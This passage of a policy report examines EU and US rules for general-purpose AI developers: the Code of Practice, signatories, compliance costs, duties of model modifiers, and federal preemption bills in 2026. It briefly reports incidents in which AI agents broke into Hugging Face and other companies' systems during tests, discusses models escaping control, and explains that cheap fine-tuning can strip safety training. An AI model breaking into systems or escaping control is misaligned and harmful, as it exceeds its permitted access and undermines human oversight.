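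The developer then compares the results with its risk criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and it cannot go ahead until the risk is acceptable. Although the developer writes the criteria itself, the Code is stricter on this point than SB 53, which does not require a developer to hold back a dangerous model.

The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type, and protecting the weights from theft. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already proved safe enough or the developer searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception is practical while there are few such evaluators, but a developer that would rather avoid outsiders has little reason to search hard.

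Before release, the developer also has to prepare a report on the model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The developer does not have to wait for permission to release the model, so this is not licensing. The public sees only summaries, which the developer publishes only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody gets hurt, whereas California requires developers to report a theft only if it causes death or injury.

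How much of this was new depends on the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the Code with companies' own frameworks, lists one each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The first five could adapt what they had, so for them the larger additions were the outside evaluators and the reports to a regulator that can ask follow-up questions. The other three would have had to start from nothing. Minimum safety requirements have the greatest effect on companies like these, if they comply.

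### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, as did the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters.

| Developer | Position in September 2026 | Stated reason |
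|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | Google signed despite fears that the rules would slow AI in Europe |
| Mistral | Signed all three chapters | Had asked for a delay to the Act a week before the Code came out |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Called the copyright provisions overreach |
| Meta | Did not sign | Legal uncertainty, and measures beyond the Act |
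| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | Not on the list | No reason on the Commission's page |

The total had fallen to 21 from the 28 names on the European Commission's list in April, as eight companies had disappeared and one had joined. All eight were small and little known, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, and several may never have trained a general-purpose model. The Commission does not explain their departure. Companies this small would almost certainly not have come under the expensive safety chapter, so compliance costs are unlikely to explain why they left.

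In July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the Act. The second criticism has some merit on outside evaluation, since the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not expressly require outsiders to do so. However, the Code is only one way to comply with the Act, and Meta was free to propose another.

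As with SB 1047, Meta opposed a rule that it could have afforded to follow more easily than most of its rivals. This was probably because duties that continue after release are hardest to meet for a company that gives away its model weights. xAI, a newcomer, accepted the safety chapter and objected to the copyright one, which does not suggest that it saw the safety duties as a barrier.

Chinese developers remain subject to the Act even if they don't sign the Code, but some may avoid the safety duties because their models fall below the EU's training-compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3, by the usual estimate, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is under a third of that threshold.

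### Two opposite complaints

In *Coded for privileged access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of weakening the Code. They reported that the Commission had invited model developers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, to special workshops with the experts drafting it. Other participants had far less contact with the experts. In the larger meetings, civil society groups and smaller businesses mostly submitted written questions and voted for the ones they liked.

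The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes a more open process, in which 13 independent experts wrote the text with contributions from over 1,000 stakeholders. Both accounts can be true, since a process can accept comments from a thousand people but give only a dozen companies a chance to talk with the experts. The experts also had a good reason to talk to developers, who knew which tests were feasible. The campaigners showed that access was unequal, but judging whether the companies used their access to weaken the Code requires looking at what changed in the drafts.

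The second complaint came on 3 July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the Act's rules on general-purpose models and on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules endangered future European champions and the ability of ordinary industries to use AI.

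Most of these companies used AI but did not train large models, so the safety chapter would not have applied to them. Their complaint about the high-risk rules was much stronger. Mistral was the obvious exception, and a week later it announced that it would sign the Code. It may have wanted more time and still found the Code acceptable. Kaplan cited the Europeans' letter to support Meta's refusal to sign. As in California, a very large company was opposing a safety rule in the name of smaller businesses.

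The Commission refused to pause the Act in 2025, but the executives later got part of what they wanted. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and their enforcement began on the original date. The delay therefore mainly helped companies that sell or use high-risk systems, and gave neither Mistral nor OpenAI more time to meet the duties for their general-purpose models.

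### What changed between the drafts

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, then missed the May deadline for the final text, which appeared on 10 July. The clearest weakening was in the risks developers had to assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks. By the third draft, it had moved to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider, along with other threats to fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this rewrote what they had agreed.

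The final text partly reversed the change. Developers now have to consider threats to fundamental rights and to society when they look for risks, but only the four risks named above automatically receive the full assessment. This reduced the work for every covered developer and, like the September amendments to SB 53, did not raise anyone's costs.

Lobbying is one possible explanation, but there was also a legal one. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter mention difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints" in their statement on it. They also kept the requirement for outside evaluators, which a Code written to please developers would probably have dropped.

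The chapter's repeated use of "state of the art" gives large developers a better opportunity to influence what their competitors must do. Signatories must have a "state-of-the-art" framework, and their safeguards will often have to match the state of the art to count as suitable. The leading developers largely decide what that is, as they would have under SB 1047's early clause on industry best practices. If Google or Anthropic invents a costly new test for its own systems, a developer that trails them may have to adopt it.

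This has limits, because the safeguards must be proportionate to the risk and the chapter recognises cheaper methods that work equally well. But a small company would have to convince the AI Office that its method is as good, which takes time and expertise. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on applying the Code consistently. In September 2026, MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reported that leading companies wanted industry-led safety standards. The burden of such standards on smaller competitors would depend largely on whether small developers and independent researchers help write them.

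### Relief for small firms and open models

Open-source developers get relief from some of the basic duties until their models carry systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
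| Risk assessment, safeguards, security and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must not only publish the weights but also let anyone use, change and share the model, without charging for access. A licence does not qualify if it limits commercial use or imposes extra conditions on companies with very many users, as Meta's Llama licence does for those with more than 700 million a month. The exemption therefore helps a university or a startup that gives everything away, but not a company that uses a free model to protect its other business.

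The open-source exemption ends above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Code makes one important allowance for developers that are behind. A model is exempt from the chapter's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leaders, so many follower developers can avoid what may be one of their largest safety expenses. They still have to assess the risks and put safeguards in the model itself.

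Small companies get much less relief under the EU rules than under California's. The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, and as a "small mid-cap" if it has fewer than 750 employees and meets somewhat higher financial limits. The Code lets these companies give less detail in their model reports, and its recitals mention simplified ways to comply and possible exemptions from some reporting, but the companies must still assess their models. The EU has no revenue threshold like California's $500 million, so a startup with no sales has to follow the safety rules if it trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

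The penalties are also harder on a small company than they first appear. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion, while one with €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, three quarters of its turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a late report, but investors in a small developer might still worry about it.

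### What compliance might cost

The chapter's recitals state that managing these risks requires "significant investment of time and resources", but give no figure. At the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute would have cost about $10 million in 2024. If the safety chapter cost a developer $2 million a year, the invented figure used earlier, that would equal 20 percent of the computing cost of one model at the threshold and 2 percent for a $100 million model. The EU's rules could therefore burden a small developer much more than SB 53 does.

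The experts who led the drafting did not intend to burden small developers and assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover far more, citing estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest it, or make clear it would enforce the rules only at the frontier. The Commission, unlike California's officials, can change the threshold without a new law. If it never does, the chapter will gradually reach much smaller companies, as Ball predicted of fixed thresholds.

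The Code encourages developers to share tests and equipment, which could reduce costs for newcomers. For example, a newcomer could reuse a good test for biological weapons risk instead of inventing its own. But larger competitors have little commercial reason to help, so a public library of tests, run by the AI Office, would be more dependable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It can also have a model taken off the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A regulation that took effect eight days later sets out how developers must give access for testing and how they can defend themselves before being fined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

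The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. The last channel could help small businesses that depend on a leading developer and get too little information from it.

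*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests. Many of the questions had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked over 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The safety questions were therefore aimed at the leading developers, while smaller ones had to answer mainly for the basic duties.

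The summer's hacking incidents soon became the main test. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic said at the end of that month that its models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. But Commission officials quoted in Foo (2026) said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. If so, the regulator knew about them before members of the Parliament did.

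In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts also held a special meeting in October on models escaping control. In November the Commission asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

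The companies may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The defence is weaker if a model involved was already on the market. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, and both companies signed it, promising to track and report serious incidents throughout. However, a voluntary promise does not extend the law. California's SB 53 did not cover the same attack on Hugging Face because its definition of harm was too narrow, and the EU Act may not cover it because it happened during a test.

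By early December 2026, the only publicly known enforcement steps were requests for information. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including how much computing power they used, and asked for the means to check these reports.

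The AI Office has few people to do the checking. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. With so few staff, the office has to rely on tests and explanations from the companies it supervises, and it has far fewer people to read those explanations than the largest companies have to write them.

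## Rules for those who fine-tune or modify someone else's model

Most small AI companies adapt someone else's model, for example to draft contracts or summarise medical records, and never train a large one themselves. Many European businesses work this way, as a Commission spokesperson noted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. If adapting a model brought all the duties of developing one, rules written for Google would apply to a company with five employees, and it would be hard to rebut the accusation that the rules shut out competitors. The EU and California both try to avoid this. Critics complain that small companies are still burdened, and that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model without taking on any duty.

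### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but does not specify when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

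A modifier above that line normally has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data cover only the data it added. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the lighter duties, which could mislead a company that modifies one of the most capable models.

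The European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind the courts. It expected few modifiers to exceed the threshold at first and said it might change its approach as modifications grew. In April 2026 it was still giving companies the same threshold.

### How much training it takes

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold by the usual estimate of training compute. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on 1 billion tokens, roughly the length of several thousand novels, takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the threshold.

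The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. A modifier exceeds the limit when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which in this case means more than 5 trillion. At the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds, the fine-tuning would cost about $420, and training up to the limit would cost about $2.1 million.

Some developers do not disclose how much computing they used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the amount and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

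| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the training compute | Line if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10²² FLOP (about $54,000) | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (about $33,000) |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about $2.1 million) | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (about $33,000) |
| A model with systemic risk that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about $17 million) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about $3.3 million) |

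The substitute figures are almost always stricter, so a modifier can be worse off when the original developer keeps its figures secret. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the modifier would become a provider after about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens would still fall well below that threshold, and a company that crossed it would mainly have paperwork to do.

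### A company that crossed the line

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, is the clearest example of a modifier above the one-third line. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much computing as the original model, or nine times the line. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reported that Cursor's share rose to 85 percent for Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base. At that share, Cursor's training used about 17 times as much computing as the line.

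These ratios may overstate what the Commission would count. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Cursor relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, and the computing used to generate those attempts might not count. But Composer 2 would still exceed the threshold if a little over a ninth of Cursor's computing counted. Cursor could also argue that a coding model is not general-purpose, since the Commission exempts models that do only a narrow range of tasks well.

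Cursor had a competitive reason for training so heavily. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which limits its freedom to set prices. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9. Heavy modification let a customer of the leading developers become their rival without training a model from scratch, but it can also make the company doing it subject to a provider's duties.

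Those duties could be extensive. When the Commission calculates a model's training compute, it includes the compute used to produce any existing weights the model builds on, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At Robinson's ratio, Composer 2 would pass that threshold if training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor would then owe the safety duties even if Moonshot did not.

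Cursor can probably afford to comply with the provider duties. Vibecoded put its parent company's annualised revenue at $2 billion in February 2026. The duties already applied when Cursor released both models, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the releases are weak evidence of how enforcement will affect companies like Cursor.

Until August 2027, the EU does favour original developers in one respect. A draft of the guidelines would have treated a developer's own later training as creating a new model if it took more than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. In the final version, everything a developer builds from the same large training run counts as the same model, however much training it adds. The Commission chose this broad definition for legal certainty, and accepts that the grace period for older models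 may therefore cover new releases built from them. A startup that did the same amount of training on someone else's old model would apparently have to comply at once.

### Whose computing California counts

SB 53 has no separate test for companies that modify someone else's model, whereas SB 1047 covered them only above a minimum amount of fine-tuning. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The text is unclear about how this applies when two companies have trained the same model.

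Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is above the threshold. The second company is a frontier developer if it has to count the first company's computing, even though it did less than a fifth of the training. If each company counts only its own computing, neither is covered.

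*California SB 53*, a guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, treats the total as cumulative and advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes the total as cumulative. That is correct for deciding whether a model is covered, but it does not determine which company is covered.

The wording favours counting each company's computing separately, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". If everyone's computing were added together, a bank with $1 billion in revenue that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model already above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a safety framework as a large frontier developer. A startup that did the same would face the law's lighter duties. The legislature is unlikely to have intended either result,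 because it said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

But counting each company's share separately leaves a gap, since two companies could together build a model above the threshold without either having any duties. The state's Department of Technology could propose a fix in its yearly recommendations. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this.

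### Contracts and uncertainty below the line

A company far below the one-third line may still have costs. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commission has not said whether successive modifications are added together, and advises companies to keep a running total. The question matters to a company like Cursor, but much less to an ordinary startup, which would have to repeat the fine-tuning in the earlier example 5,000 times to reach the line.

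The more serious uncertainty is who is responsible for a modified model when the modification falls below the one-third threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider usually is, even though it did not make the changes, but sees a possible exception if the modifier sells the model under its own name. Many startups do that, so a broad exception would remove much of the protection that the one-third rule gives them. The Commission's guidelines weigh against such an exception, because they make a modifier a provider only if the change is significant.

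The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed, so Orrick advises providers to require this by contract. It suggests terms that would:

- oblige the modifier to report its changes and submit to audits
- make it pay for updating the provider's regulatory documents
- limit what fine-tuning it may do
- make it cover any fine that the provider receives because of the modifier's breach

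A startup has little power to negotiate such terms with a leading developer, which may also be its competitor. The promise to cover fines could ruin the startup, because the maximum fine depends on the *provider's* turnover and a contract without a cap would pass on the whole fine. Audits could also show a leading developer how a potential rival improves its models.

This is a plausible way for a safety rule to strengthen large companies without imposing any legal duty on small ones. But Orrick was advising providers on what to demand and did not report what their contracts contain. Wharton's *SB 53* similarly predicts that investors, customers and supply-chain contracts could put pressure on companies below California's thresholds, but gives no examples. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that companies have argued the distinctions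 about modification remain hard to interpret, which is slightly more direct evidence. None of these sources measures what modifiers have paid or identifies any that abandoned a product.

Startups can also avoid much of the burden in two ways. One is to build on a model with a genuinely open licence. A provider loses the Act's open-source exemption if it restricts modification, except through proportionate terms meant to prevent serious harm, so it has a reason not to impose most of the conditions Orrick suggests. The other is to fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important sign of who modified a model, so the original developer may then count as the modifier.

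### Removing safeguards for a few cents

A compute test measures how much training someone did, not its purpose. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a modifier overriding a developer's training that taught a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. It also cites experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards.

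According to OpenAI's guidance, about 200,000 tokens can be enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and would cost about 8 cents. The one-third threshold is 25 million times higher. Removing safeguards might take more compute, but a thousand times as much would still cost only $84.

The EU's one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could in principle treat anyone who removes a model's safeguards as a provider, since doing so could significantly change the model's systemic risk. But the Commission has told companies that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that did a small amount of fine-tuning would therefore have good reason to object to being treated as a provider.

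The original developer still has some responsibility. If its model carries systemic risk, it has to assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, and it can easily foresee that others could cheaply remove the safeguards. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so a large developer's safety framework should arguably also address the removal of safeguards. A developer can refuse suspicious fine-tuning requests only if it keeps its weights private. If it publishes the weights of a model below the systemic-risk threshold, the AI Act's safety duties apply to neither the developer nor the modifier.

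Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover an 8-cent modification would also cover every hobbyist and startup. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider measuring changes in a model's behaviour directly. That could detect missing safeguards however little computing was involved, but the researchers found it difficult to say how much change should count and called for experiments. A small company would also have to pay for tests just to learn whether the rules covered it. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a legal test that combines compute with other factors.

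Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those modifiers might have to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But they may not know enough about the underlying model to do this well, and the original developer cannot predict every modification.

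Another approach is to prohibit a harmful purpose, regardless of how much computing is used. A 2025 British bill, for example, proposed to criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. A similar ban on deliberately removing safeguards against weapons of mass destruction would cost an honest startup almost nothing, but it would not cover a company that weakened them by accident.

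## The push to override state AI laws in the name of small developers

The burden on small companies is also the main argument for overriding state AI laws. Since early 2025, technology companies, investors and the Trump administration have asked Congress to do this, often arguing that a startup cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents reply that the largest developers are using small ones as a pretext to escape laws that apply only to the largest. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed an override, and a sponsor of the leading House bill planned to rewrite it so that stronger state laws would remain in force.

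### From the moratorium to the executive order

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported. Two months later the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without offering federal safety rules in their place.

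Senator Ted Cruz introduced a nearly identical version in the Senate but dropped an exemption for criminal laws. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority only if its provisions mainly concern federal money, and the Senate parliamentarian questioned whether the ban did. Cruz then tied the ban more closely to a $500 million addition to federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that the new text was still a blanket ban and probably put the whole $42.5 billion grant programme at stake.

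On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise on a shorter pause collapsed. In November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the yearly defence bill, according to the same think tank's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The final bill left it out.

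President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it denied some broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". One of its stated reasons is that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the challenge to Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder one based on notifying people. The suits may have pushed Colorado towards this, although its legislators had already postponed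 the original act in 2025.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such power.

### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the first detailed bipartisan answer on 4 June. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), their 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Large frontier developers would have had to carry out risk management plans and report critical safety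 incidents to a federal centre.

The law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the override could cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that Congress could remove state laws immediately, while the tests and qualified assessors needed for federal oversight did not yet exist.

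Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It sorts developers into tiers by spending as well as revenue, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
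| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, both over three years | Let a federally licensed verifier judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

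These thresholds would be harder than California's on some newcomers. A company that earned $200 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would need a framework and an audit, whereas under SB 53 it would have only the light duties. It could afford the framework and audit, since even at $2 million a year they would cost $6 million over the three years, or 0.3 percent of its AI spending.

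The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Like licensing, a suspension would hurt a newcomer with a single product more than it would hurt Google. Unlike licensing, it would not require developers to get permission in advance. The bill includes prison terms of up to ten years, but only for wilfully violating an emergency order or causing someone else to do so.

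The bill would override state rules on disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three state frontier AI laws as the bill's targets. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

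On these three subjects, the override would protect every developer, including those with no federal duties. No state could require the developer of a model below 10²⁶ FLOP to disclose its tests for catastrophic risk, even if the model proved dangerous. Federal officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Small developers would benefit, but smaller models may be just as dangerous to the public, as Newsom warned when he vetoed SB 1047.

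The bill has stricter incident reporting rules than California's SB 53. Developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face that SB 53 did not cover.

### Where the fight stands in December 2026

The summer's incidents changed the debate in the Senate. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. The draft would override state AI laws, but it would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, and it would let the government block the release of unsafe ones. The negotiators had not published a text.

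On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to senators with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked that states keep the right to go further. By the end of the month, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

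Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The same day Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the plan as "a floor – not a ceiling".

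| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Risk plans and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk, with no end date | Reports, frameworks and audits, depending on size |
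| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the details unpublished | A duty to prevent catastrophes, and a power to block releases |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only weaker laws | Full text unpublished |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stronger | Frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models |

None of these is law. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to stop a broad override in the House. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overturning a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so Democrats cannot pass a strict federal law without Republican votes.

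A federal floor would do little for companies that want one national rule, because they would still have to follow every stronger state law. It would also raise the legal question of whether a state law that is stricter on audits but looser on reporting counts as more protective.

### The argument about small developers

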